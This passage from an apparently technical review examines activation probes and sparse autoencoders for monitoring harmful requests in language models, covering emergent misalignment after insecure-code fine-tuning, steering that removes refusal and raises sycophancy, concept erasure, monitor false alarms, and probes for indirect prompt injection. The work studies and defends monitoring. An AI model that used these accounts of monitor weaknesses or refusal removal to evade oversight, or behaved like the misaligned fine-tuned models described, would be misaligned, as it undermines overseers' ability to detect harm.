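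One of those tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature did this in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all, so it represented a narrower concept than the probe needed.

The most favourable results for SAEs come from a different way of combining tokens. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) studied a version of ChatGPT-4o at OpenAI. They took the highest value each SAE feature reached anywhere in a passage, then trained a probe on 1,000 selected features. Given enough training data, these probes beat ordinary last-token probes at detecting harassment, violence and factual errors. For harassment, even probes using ten features were competitive. Taking the maximum of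 raw activations didn't give the same benefit, presumably because a single coordinate of a hidden state has no fixed meaning.

However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that much of this advantage disappears against a stronger baseline. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks. Taking maxima across tokens raised this to 19.6% on a sample of 60 tasks. When the standard probes could also combine tokens, using a learned attention weight for each one, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

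Tillman and Mossing's SAE probes also transferred worse than last-token probes in two of four tests. The weakness appeared when the probes were trained on English and tested on other languages. Tillman and Mossing prefer a method that doesn't need an SAE. It adds a question after the passage, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and trains an ordinary probe on the model's last token. This needed less training data and generalised better, but the model has to process the passage again. SAE probes avoid the second pass, though somebody has to train the SAE first, and this one used activations from 136 billion tokens before fine-tuning.

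Later work mostly agrees. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes with Llama 3.1 8B to detect malicious prompts, holding out each of 18 datasets in turn for testing. Probes on raw activations had a pooled AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.838 for probes on SAE features. The two kinds of probe used different layers, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because raw-activation probes were about as accurate at the SAE's layer as at the layer Fomin chose. The methods can look equal on an easier test. *NeuroFilter* (2026), a study of privacy filters for AI agents, reports 99.58% accuracy for its best SAE probe and 90–100% for linear probes.

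### What the negative results mean

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in an online exchange about the DeepMind work that these experiments don't really test SAEs. In Marks's view, they test whether classifiers improve when they depend on only a few human-readable concepts. That could be false for reasons unrelated to SAEs, so even a perfect SAE might not give probes that generalise better. The two-concept example supports this, since a perfect dictionary made the automatically chosen probe worse.

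Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts. The rebuilt hidden states lose information, which supports his view. But the gap could also mean that the model has no single concept matching the label "harmful intent". An ordinary probe can match such a label by combining hundreds of small signals, which a probe on a few features cannot do.

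SAEs have so far been a poor replacement for a well-trained ordinary probe for monitoring. The results are weaker evidence about whether the model's own concepts are separate, because an SAE can miss a distinction that the hidden state contains.

### Odd pairings that recur across models

Some of the mixing may also be more stable than expected from random packing. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) looked for pairs of SAE features with unrelated meanings but similar directions in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, using dictionaries of 32,768 features. A pair counted if its directions had a cosine similarity above 0.4, its descriptions had little in common, and a similar pair existed in the other model.

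In total, 459,229 pairs of features had overlapping directions despite dissimilar descriptions. That number is hard to interpret alone because each dictionary contains over 500 million possible pairs. When two language models looked for hidden connections, at least one found a plausible link for only 27.7% of the pairs. In a separate test, a language model compared an overlapping pair with a pair whose descriptions were equally dissimilar but whose directions overlapped much less. It judged the overlapping pair more closely related in 64.3% of 3,800 cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some pairings may therefore reflect weak associations in the training text. For example, one links Beethoven with frustration, perhaps because so much writing about him mentions deafness.

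The better evidence comes from larger models. Gong and colleagues took text snippets that activated an overlapping feature in the small models and added them before prompts for Llama 3.1 70B. Place names appeared in the model's top 30 predictions 28.2% of the time with these snippets, compared with 24.5% with random ones. For science words, the figures were 48.2% and 42.2%. Science words showed no such effect in Gemma 2 9B (20.4% against 20.2%), and several other kinds of words showed no clear transfer.

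The evidence supports the claim that some overlaps between concepts recur across models because the models learn from similar text. This is weaker than the statement by Gong and colleagues, in a summary for the ICLR 2026 conference, that superposition is "NOT random". It still matters for monitoring, because false alarms caused by recurring overlaps would remain after retraining a model or averaging the probes of several models. If each training run mixed concepts at random, retraining would replace one set of odd false alarms with another, and averaging would cancel many of them. None of the transfer tests used harm as a target concept, so it isn't known whether risk probes inherit false alarms in this way.

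### Using SAEs to audit a probe

SAEs have been more useful for finding what a probe relies on. Early in their project, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. Only the Alpaca data contained questions, and every harmful example was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well by treating questions as safe. The researchers removed this and other differences in format before comparing the methods. The ordinary probe outperformed the SAE, but it had benefited from the problem the SAE helped them find.

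An ordinary probe can sometimes reveal such shortcuts too. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82 and fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. When they ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also scored highest on punctuation. The SAE is mostly just more convenient, because its features often already have descriptions and it can list several shortcuts separately, whereas an ordinary probe combines them in a single direction.

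Fomin's audit of the malicious-prompt classifier shows how this can work systematically. Fomin trained the classifier on SAE features and recorded the weight w of each one, then retrained it without each dataset in turn. A feature's retention is the lowest share of its original weight that remains:

r = min over datasets i of (w without dataset i) / w

Suppose a feature's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when the company emails are left out of the harmless data. Its retention is at most 0.125 (0.1/0.8), so it probably detects email formatting more than safety. By this measure, 28–44% of the most important features were shortcuts that depended on particular datasets. Fomin used retention to correct the explanations for individual alarms, which changed the ranking of the top 20 features for about 98% of prompts. Although retention identified the shortcuts, standard methods for removing dataset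 differences failed to close the performance gap between familiar and new data.

An audit can also mislead if it looks only at directions. A probe with direction v gives a hidden state roughly the score

v·h ≈ f₁(v·d₁) + f₂(v·d₂) + …

where f is the strength of an SAE feature and d its direction. A feature that lies close to the probe's direction contributes nothing if it never fires. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B while the model was under instructions to lie. They ranked SAE features by closeness to the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly the model's answer depended on them. The top 100 of each list had only 12 features in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

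Removing 16 features that were on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that were only near the probe's direction changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues also considered how active the features were, removing the 16 they chose changed 17.6%. An auditor therefore needs typical activations as well as directions to explain a probe's score, and has to intervene to find out what drives the model's behaviour.

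### From auditing to repair

Marks thinks a fairer use of SAEs is to let people exclude features they recognise as irrelevant. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a standard test of this kind. Researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, then switch off the SAE features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well on a similar task.

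The equivalent for a risk probe would be to remove the features for malware, poisons and weapons while keeping those for the requested act. Feature absorption would make the removal incomplete, because the ransomware feature would still contain malware content after the malware feature was removed. If a single feature merged topic and harm, removing the topic would also remove some of the harm signal.

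This appears to be untested on harmful and legitimate requests about the same subject. Schwarz explicitly excluded sparse learned features from the matched-pair study. The nearest experiments are in *REINS* (2026) and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). *REINS* generates a matched safe prompt for each harmful one, but uses SAE features to steer the model towards refusal, not to monitor requests. The second paper's evaluation includes 250 safe and 200 unsafe XSTest prompts, but many of the safe ones share a word with dangerous requests rather than a subject.

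The choice of probe could matter as much as the choice of SAE dictionary. Most SAE probes add up the strengths of their features, so a strong enough malware feature can trigger an alarm by itself. *GateWatch* (2026) builds monitors from small logical circuits over named SAE features, which could in principle require both "malware" and "deploy" before raising an alarm. A useful test would fix the monitor's features and threshold before using any matched pairs, then compare the monitor's false alarms with those of an ordinary probe at the same detection rate.

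## Experiments that push on one concept and watch the others

The cosine between two concept directions measures how much they overlap, but not whether the overlap affects what the model does. To test this, researchers change one concept and measure what happens to the others. They can change the concept by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a small dataset), steering it (adding or removing a direction while it runs), or trying to erase the concept from its hidden states.

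### Spillover in fine-tuning

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models they had fine-tuned on insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) proposes that overlapping directions cause it.

Their argument treats a hidden state as a sum of SAE features, each with its own direction d. Fine-tuning on insecure code favours hidden states that contain more of the insecure-code feature. As a rough approximation, it therefore moves the hidden state along that feature's direction by some amount α:

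Δh ≈ α d_insecure

The reading of any other feature j is the dot product of the hidden state with dⱼ, so it changes by

Δfⱼ ≈ α (dⱼ · d_insecure)

If a toxic feature has a cosine of 0.2 with the insecure-code feature, training that raises the insecure-code reading raises the toxic reading by a fifth as much, even though the training data contain nothing toxic. It doesn't change the reading of a feature perpendicular to the insecure-code feature.

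The derivation simplifies a lot. Fine-tuning adjusts weights in many layers, so the real change may not follow a single direction. Most SAEs also have a threshold below which a feature counts as inactive, so a small push might not activate it.

To test the idea, Minegishi and colleagues fine-tuned five models on Python code with security flaws, such as giving every user full access to a file, and separately on secure code. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, including "How do I make a quick buck?" GPT-4o graded the replies, and the researchers counted those that were coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment with human values. Before fine-tuning, the models gave no such replies.

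They also used SAEs to pick the 100 features most correlated with each of insecure code, secure code, and toxic text. To compare two groups, they averaged the highest cosines between the groups' features.

| Model | Cosine with toxic features: secure code | Cosine with toxic features: insecure code | Misaligned replies after secure code | Misaligned replies after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
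| Gemma 2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

Taking the highest cosine inflates these figures. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the highest of 100 cosines between random directions would average about 0.05, so the secure-code features are about as close to the toxic ones as random directions would be. The insecure-code features are clearly closer in all five models.

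The cosines are much worse at predicting which models give more misaligned replies. Within the Gemma family, both the cosine and the number of misaligned replies fall as the models get larger. But Llama has the highest cosine and gave fewer misaligned replies than three of the other four models. Across the five models, the correlation between the insecure-code cosine and the number of misaligned replies is only about 0.03. The formula allows for this, because α could differ between models and the cosine doesn't measure it. The SAEs also came from different developers. Still, something other than this overlap must contribute a good deal, because Gemma 2 2B gave 56 misaligned replies after training on secure code, with a cosine near chance, while Llama gave only 35 after training on insecure code, with a cosine of 0.303.

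Results on bad advice are mixed too. In Gemma 2 2B, features for incorrect health, career and legal advice had cosines of 0.254 to 0.280 with toxic features, compared with 0.209 for insecure code. Training on such advice also produced three to four times as many misaligned replies as training on insecure code, which fits the formula. However, the 9B model gave more misaligned replies than the 2B model on all three kinds of advice (546 against 297 for health), while for code the 2B model gave more.

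It is also unclear what the selected features represent. To find the insecure-code features, the researchers asked the model to classify code as "insecure" or "secure" and recorded the last token before the answer. Some of the features could therefore reflect the word the model was about to produce. But automatic descriptions of several features mention file handling and user permissions, which suggests that the method found at least some real coding concepts. The toxic features mainly promote swear words, while the misaligned replies included a plan to start a cult and a claim that AIs are superior to humans, so a general feature for malice would have been a more natural target.

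### Filtering the training data

Minegishi and colleagues also tried using the overlap to prevent misalignment. They mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half of the examples closest to the toxic features, and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the rest.

| Training data | Misaligned replies | Perplexity on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 87 | 1.705 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.766 |
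| Half removed by a language-model judge | 59 | 1.820 |
| Half nearest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.760 |

Removing the nearest half cut misaligned replies by 34.5%. The advantage over the language-model judge is only two replies, well within the noise for counts of this size.

The filter seems to have picked out examples that contribute more than their share to misalignment, which is the best evidence in the study that closeness to toxic features matters. Training on secure code alone gave 56 misaligned replies, almost the same as the 57 after filtering, so the filter could simply have removed most of the insecure code. But in that case the model should have become worse at predicting insecure code than after random removal. Instead, its perplexity on insecure code, which measures how poorly it predicts that text, was slightly lower.

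This doesn't prove that spillover is the mechanism. Examples close to toxic features might have more malicious content and so teach malice directly. Minegishi and colleagues call their analysis "primarily correlational" and note that they haven't tried moving two features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment changes. That experiment would test the formula much more directly.

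### Persona features

OpenAI researchers explain emergent misalignment differently, proposing that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. They compared SAE features in GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. Several of the features that strengthened most were related to misaligned personas, and steering with these features could make a model more or less misaligned.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* added results for the 1,000 features that had weakened most. Many of those that best restored good behaviour concerned answering questions or giving advice. The feature that had weakened most is strongly active at the token that opens each assistant reply. Strengthening it brought both misaligned and incoherent replies below 1% in every misaligned model the researchers tested. But weakening the restorative features in the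 original model often did little, so OpenAI describes them as protecting against misalignment and the misaligned-persona features as driving it.

The two explanations are compatible. A misaligned-persona feature might lie close to the features for bad advice, and spillover would then strengthen it. More simply, if playing a careless or malicious character makes bad advice more likely, training will strengthen that character's feature directly, even if its direction is perpendicular to every feature for the advice itself. Under the spillover formula, the assistant feature would weaken only if the dot product were negative, but this weakening would be expected if one persona replaces another.

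The difference matters when developers keep using a monitor after fine-tuning the model. If every hidden state moves by the same amount along one direction, a harm probe's scores all shift equally. Their ranking stays the same, so the developers only need to set a new threshold. A change of persona could affect some requests much more than others, and the developers might then need to retrain the probe.

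### What moves when researchers remove refusal

Fine-tuning changes many things at once. Steering is a more precise intervention, because the researcher chooses the direction. One way to steer is to add the direction v to the hidden state, and another is to remove whatever part of the hidden state lies along it:

h′ = h + αv  or  h′ = h − (v·h)v

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They steered the models to refuse less, to make fewer things up, or to show less bias, and tested them on 18 datasets covering nine areas of behaviour. They summarise the side effects as

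entanglement = √( mean of (score after steering − score before)² )

where the mean covers the datasets outside the target area. "Entanglement" here describes behaviour, so it doesn't refer to directions or to a probe's scores. The squares mean that improvements count as much as damage, and that one large change can dominate. If one dataset out of 15 moves by 40 points and the others don't move, the result is about 10 points.

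Removing refusal changed nearly everything tested; the exception was GPQA, a set of expert-level questions in subjects such as physics and biology. The models became more sycophantic (readier to agree with whatever the user says) and tried harder to keep users talking. Effects on moral judgment and explicit bias ranged from severe in Llama to negligible in Qwen, and scores on commonsense morality fell by up to 26%. The most successful methods removed the refusal direction instead of adding a vector. Siu and colleagues didn't test strengthening refusal, because it is known to make models refuse everything.

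They suggest that superposition could explain such side effects, but call this a "candidate hypothesis" and add that their findings don't depend on it. To confirm the hypothesis, someone would have to identify the overlapping features behind a particular side effect and show that the steering direction contains them.

Sycophancy has a plausible alternative explanation. A model may use some of the same machinery to disagree with a user as it does to refuse a request. Removing that machinery would make the model more agreeable even if the directions for "harmful request" and "flattery" were perpendicular. Zhao and colleagues' steering test, in which the refusal direction mostly promoted negative words, is consistent with this explanation.

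Other side effects are harder to explain by a shared function. Steering against answers that contradict the supplied text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. If hallucination and politics were linked in meaning, both models should have shifted the same way. Side effects also depend on how the steering direction is estimated. Of two methods for reducing unsupported claims in Llama, one made answers that contradict the supplied text rarer and the other made them more common. A side effect may therefore come from something else that a method's direction captured, just as a probe can learn the topic along with the harm.

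Siu and colleagues could reduce the side effects by steering only when the cosine between a prompt's activations and a reference vector exceeded a threshold. This check is a small activation monitor. For refusal, conditional steering matched the effect of unrestricted steering with much smaller side effects. It did worse for bias because the bias prompts resembled the everyday instructions that the researchers had used for calibration, so the monitor raised false alarms and switched on the steering when it shouldn't have.

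### Side effects that follow meaning

Side effects can also be quite predictable, unlike the political shifts, which look arbitrary. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) studies the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, it builds a direction by averaging the vector differences within ten pairs of opposites.

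Many pairs of these directions had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Scales whose word ratings rose and fell together in a survey of 1,750 Americans tended to have similar directions in Gemma 3 12B, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two measures. Ivanov and colleagues would call this overlap structural, because it comes from how the concepts are related.

The researchers then moved one word's vector along one scale and asked the model about the word on another. For example, they might push "winter" towards "beautiful" and ask whether the model associates winter more with "kind" or "cruel". Each push was 35% of the vector's length, and they then rescaled the vector to its original length. Making winter more beautiful also made the model more likely to call it kind.

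Arithmetic guarantees some change in the reading. With a cosine of 0.3, the push moves the word along the other scale by 0.35 × 0.3, or about 10% of its length before rescaling. The experiment shows that the dozens of later layers process this shift, at least in part, as a real change in meaning, which arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee. The evidence is that the side effects on the model's answers grew in proportion to the cosine. For the most similar scales, these side effects averaged about 10 percentage points in the 1B model and were smaller in the 12B and 27B models. The experiment supports the spillover formula better than the fine-tuning results do, since Kozlowski and colleagues controlled the push and measured its effect across hundreds of pairs of scales. However, they changed single words at the model's input, whereas a concept such as harmful intent forms in later layers from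 many words.

An obvious remedy is to force the directions apart. Whitening does roughly this by rescaling the space so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction:

w′ = Σ^(−1/2) w

Here Σ is the covariance of the vectors across the vocabulary. Whitening can reduce side effects, but it lowered the directions' agreement with the human ratings by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that some overlap is part of the meaning. People who call something kind are also more likely to call it soft, and a model that kept the two ideas perpendicular would represent them less faithfully.

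That is a good reason not to whiten a model's representations in general, but it matters less for a risk monitor, which doesn't need to reproduce people's associations. Most people presumably associate malware with harm, and a monitor that reproduced that association would block the security analyst's question. Developers can also correct the probe alone and leave the model unchanged, so any distortion affects only the score.

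### Erasing a harmful concept

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* that harmful and legitimate content generally can't be separated, even in principle. If they are right, no correction will help. They ask whether a function r can change the hidden states X so that they contain no information about a label Z, harmful or benign, while keeping the model's useful abilities.

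A small change to the hidden states can give harmful and benign requests the same average, and then no linear probe can do better than guessing. A nonlinear probe may still succeed. If benign requests all sit at 0 along some direction and harmful ones sit at −1 or 1 equally often, both averages are 0, but the distance from 0 identifies every harmful request. Full erasure therefore has to make the edited hidden state, r(X), statistically independent of the harmful-or-benign label, Z.

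The theorem in the May 2025 version assumes only that X and Z are dependent, meaning the hidden states carry some information about harm. According to the theorem, the best erasing function is then a constant, which gives every request the same hidden state and so destroys all useful information.

This conclusion doesn't follow from that assumption. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, one for harm and one for the language of the prompt, which is unrelated to harm. Setting the harm coordinate to zero erases harm completely and leaves the language unchanged. The result is independent of the label but not constant, and it distorts the hidden states less than a constant would. The proof wrongly assumes that an output independent of the label must be the same for every request with that label.

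A sounder limit appears in Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They assume that a concept C and all the remaining information U together determine the hidden state, X = f(U, C), and that different combinations always give different hidden states. The function f can be as nonlinear as it likes. If U and C are independent, erasure can in principle be perfect. Take an erased version Z of the hidden state (not the label this time) that is independent of C. If a decoder can rebuild X exactly from Z and C, then

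I(X; Z) = H(U)

so Z keeps all the remaining information. If U and C are dependent, keeping all of U and erasing all of C are incompatible, because part of U reveals C.

Harm and topic are statistically dependent in real traffic. Suppose half of all requests concern malware, and 40% of those are harmful, compared with 10% of the rest, so 25% of all requests are harmful. If the hidden state still showed that a request was about malware after harm had been erased, an observer could raise the estimated probability of harm from 25% to 40%. Erasing all information about harm would therefore require removing some information about topic too.

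This limit doesn't depend on the angle between the harm and topic directions. Making them perpendicular wouldn't help, because the dependence between harm and topic comes from who sends which requests. If harm and topic were independent but their directions overlapped, removing the harm direction would only weaken the topic's signal, and without noise the topic could still be read perfectly from what remained. Simai and colleagues also found in a simulation that a small dependence caused only a small loss. Their main test removed gender from representations of professional biographies while keeping profession, and harmful requests could behave differently.

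Yang and colleagues' proposed remedy doesn't depend on their theorem. They rewrite the model's training data so that each reply begins with explicit reasoning to identify any potentially unsafe concept in the request and decide how to respond. They expect this to concentrate the harmful concept and simplify the boundary between harmful and benign representations, so that ordinary linear erasure works better. They report that, across several models and intervention methods, the remedy significantly reduced the success of jailbreaks, including kinds that differed from the training data, while performance on mathematics and coding stayed strong.

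These results support the training method more than the explanation for it. A model that has learned to look for unsafe concepts before answering may resist jailbreaks whether or not its representations have become easier to separate. Also, an overly broad erasure would first damage answers to legitimate questions about poisons or malware, and mathematics and coding tasks contain few of these.

### Side effects and monitoring errors

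If an intervention on one concept also changes another, this shows that the two share some of the model's mechanisms, but a monitor can still read them separately. In the earlier two-concept model with overlapping directions, pushing a hidden state along the harmful-act direction also raises the topic reading. A well-trained probe still did well there because, unlike the push, it can subtract the overlap.

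When the topic and harm directions are perpendicular, the same push along the harm direction doesn't change the topic reading. But the model with perpendicular directions had the worse monitor when the probe's training data didn't separate topic from harm.

Side effects can also arise after the layer that the monitor reads. If later layers use a refusal signal to set how firmly the model disagrees with a user, removing that signal would change both refusal and disagreement, even if the monitor's layer represents the two separately.

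A more useful intervention for a developer is to push on the topic and watch the probe. Adding α of the topic direction to a hidden state changes the score of a linear probe v by

Δs = α (v · w_topic)

If moving the hidden state along a topic direction greatly changed the harm probe's output, the probe would be relying on the topic. Finding a topic direction that doesn't also encode harm is difficult, because it requires legitimate requests about the dangerous subject. A developer who has such requests can instead run them through the monitor and count the false alarms.

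## Tests on harmful and legitimate requests about the same topic

The most direct way to test whether a monitor responds to harm or only to dangerous subjects is to give it harmful and legitimate requests about the same subject. Schwarz did this with 450 matched pairs in *The Entanglement Wall*, which first appeared in July 2026. Probes that had looked almost perfect on ordinary test data flagged most of the legitimate requests. Schwarz has since revised the paper, but figures from the first version, which differ from those below, are still in circulation.

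### The matched pairs

Schwarz tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The main probe for each model was the mean-difference probe described earlier, trained on broad prompts, with a threshold meant to catch 95% of harmful ones. Schwarz froze the layer, direction and threshold before testing the probes on the pairs.

Language models drafted the pairs. For the main set of 70, Qwen2.5 32B wrote two candidate pairs for each of 70 slots, spread evenly over ten categories of request, and Schwarz reviewed all 140 without using any probe results. The two requests in a pair had to be about the same concrete topic and take a similar form. A request counted as harmful only if fulfilling it would materially help someone do harm. Dangerous vocabulary alone did not make a request harmful, so a request to translate or moderate harmful material counted as legitimate. Authorisation counted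 only if the request mentioned it, which excludes most cases where the deciding fact is missing from the text. The other three sets contain 43, 120 and 217 pairs.

These are the results on the main set, with XSTest, the benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, for comparison:

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs in which the harmful half scored higher | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests flagged | XSTest prompts flagged |
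|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 3 of 250 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 1 of 250 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 | 0 of 250 |

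The other three sets gave similar results. AUROC fell by 0.165 to 0.344 compared with the broad test, and the probes flagged 47% to 100% of the legitimate requests.

### How a probe can rank well and still flag nearly everything

The Llama figures look contradictory because the probe flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests, even though it usually scored the harmful request in a pair higher than the legitimate one and raised no false alarms on XSTest.

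The position of the threshold explains this result. All 250 XSTest prompts scored below it, and 139 of the 140 matched requests, both harmful and legitimate, scored above it. The threshold therefore separates requests about dangerous subjects from other requests, and that distinction was enough to classify the training data.

The harmful request scored higher than the legitimate one in 83% of the 70 matched pairs. But some pairs scored much higher than others overall, so 14 of the 70 legitimate requests scored above the median harmful request, and 17 of the harmful requests scored below the median legitimate request. Across all 4,900 comparisons between a harmful and a legitimate request, the harmful request scored higher in about 3,435, or 70%.

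Raising the threshold helps only partly. Schwarz chose new thresholds on four fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest, then averaged the share of harmful requests missed and the share of legitimate ones flagged. Random guessing would give a balanced error of 50%. The error was 33% for Llama and 23% for the two Qwen models, which did best.

A separate threshold for each of the ten categories probably wouldn't help much either. For Llama, Schwarz also compared harmful requests with randomly chosen legitimate ones from the same category. The harmful request scored higher 71% of the time, almost the same as across all categories. So the differences in score level between pairs seem to come more from each pair's specific topic or wording than from its broad category. The 71% is a rough estimate because each category has only seven pairs.

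Length may also have raised the false-alarm rate. Each request in the main set has 20 to 38 words, while XSTest prompts are mostly short questions. Schwarz's probe pools tokens by taking maxima, which extra tokens can raise but never lower, so longer prompts might score higher whatever they ask for. Length wouldn't explain why harmful and legitimate requests overlap, since both requests in each pair fall in the same range of lengths.

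The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. It was near zero on XSTest, where many prompts share only a word with dangerous requests. Llorente-Saguer reported much better results with a similar probe, whose direction still worked on hard benign prompts. This doesn't conflict with Schwarz's study, where the probes also did well on everything except the matched pairs. But benign prompts can cause false alarms without being matched to harmful ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmful-sounding benign prompts in an independent set, and that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another.

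### Better probes on the same pairs

Schwarz's other experiments show that activations can reveal more than they did in the mean-difference tests. The table gives results on the main set. Its last column is the balanced error with a new threshold chosen on other matched pairs.

| Classifier | Training data | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced error, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
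| Mean-difference probe | Broad prompts | 0.701–0.860 | 94–100% | 69–99% | 23–33% |
| Logistic probe | Broad prompts | 0.799–0.893 | 43–67% | 1–7% | 16–30% |
| Covariance-corrected probe | 43 categories | 0.945–0.974 | 94–97% | 16–26% | 7–9% |
| Logistic probe | Matched pairs | 0.986–0.995 | – | – | 4–9% |
| Word or character counts (TF-IDF) | Broad prompts | 0.535–0.567 | 73–79% | 66–80% | 44–50% |
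| Word or character counts (TF-IDF) | Matched pairs | 0.954–0.955 | – | – | 12–16% |

The logistic probe used the same broad data and threshold rule as the mean-difference probe, but it made the opposite error. On Llama, it flagged only 5 of the 70 legitimate requests but missed 33 of the 70 harmful ones. Two nonlinear designs also missed many harmful requests. Across all three designs and five models, the detection rate was 20–67%, although the same probes caught at least 92% of new AdvBench requests. Thresholds that worked on AdvBench were too low for the mean-difference probe and too high for the other three, and the developer could not have predicted from the broad data which error to expect.

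The covariance-corrected probe did much better, although its training data contained no matched pairs. It was trained on roughly 3,000 requests, which were more numerous and more varied than the broad prompts. It ranked all 70 pairs correctly in all three models that Schwarz tested. However, its false-alarm rate rose from 1 in 479 on the data used to set the threshold to between 11 and 18 in 70 on the matched pairs. On the other three sets, it caught 81–91% of harmful requests and flagged 5–14% of legitimate ones. These results may be somewhat optimistic, because Schwarz chose this method for the threshold test after seeing how well it ranked the pairs.

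Probes trained on matched pairs did best and also transferred to two of the other sets, where logistic and nonlinear versions reached an AUROC of 0.930–0.982. The hidden states must therefore contain enough information to separate most of these requests, so the broad probe's failure doesn't show that the concepts unavoidably overlap.

The word-count results make the success harder to interpret. After broad training, word and character counts ranked the pairs little better than chance, while activation probes reached at least 0.701, so the activations contained information that the counts missed. But after training on matched pairs, the counts reached 0.955. Schwarz also found no measurable improvement from adding activation scores to a text-only classifier.

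Some of these word cues are valid. If harmful requests use "deploy" and their partners use "analyse", a word count detects the requested action, which is what the label describes. Other cues may come from the typical wording of the language model that drafted the pairs. In either case, the probes' success after matched training doesn't show that they use more than individual words.

### How strong the evidence is

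Schwarz set criteria for an "Entanglement Wall" in advance and applied them to each model's mean-difference probe. The entire 95% confidence interval had to be above 0.10 for the drop in AUROC, above 50% for the share of pairs ranked correctly, and above 20% for the balanced error with the new threshold. The original threshold also had to fail clearly in at least one way, for instance by flagging more than 20% of the matched legitimate requests. The Llama model and both Mistral models met every criterion. The two Qwen models gave mixed results because their intervals for balanced error extended down to 17%, and the interval for Qwen2.5 32B's AUROC drop extended down to 0.086.

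Schwarz was also the only human reviewer. As a check, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol labelled all 900 requests one at a time and agreed with Schwarz on 94%. Removing the pairs on which they disagreed changed no AUROC by more than 0.023, so mislabelled requests are unlikely to explain the main result. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged that the two halves of a pair had the same topic in 93% of its readings, but the same form in only 72%. Differences in form may be one of the cues that helped the word counts.

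The pairs are also synthetic. They can show that a probe fails on a certain kind of legitimate request, but not how often real users send such requests. A compressed version of Qwen2.5 32B drafted the main set, and Qwen2.5 32B also had the highest AUROC on it. Schwarz couldn't determine whether these are connected.

The five tested models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They are also too few, and differ too much from each other in training data and design, to establish whether the problem shrinks with size. The two largest had the smallest AUROC drops, but Mistral Small 24B still flagged 68 of 70 legitimate requests.

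### Adding matched negatives to the training data

If a probe's training data lacks legitimate requests on dangerous subjects, the obvious remedy is to add them. The best controlled test of this remedy comes from a related problem, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails, web pages or files that an AI agent reads. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained probes on six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters to detect such instructions.

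Researchers usually train these probes on runs that contain an attack. The positive examples are the moments just after the agent has read the injected text, and the negative examples are the other moments in the same runs. The two groups also differ in their position in the conversation and in how much the agent has just read. Without using the model, a classifier given only seven numbers describing position and length reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.98 on the usual test.

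Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of matched negative, "clean twins", which show the same moment in the same task without the injection, and "look-alikes", which have the attack's formatting but contain a harmless notice. They also added some attacks as plain text so that formatting alone would not predict the label. The table shows the median share of each kind of text that the same classifier flagged, with and without these additions. "Familiar" applications were in the training data, though with different tasks, and "new" ones were not.

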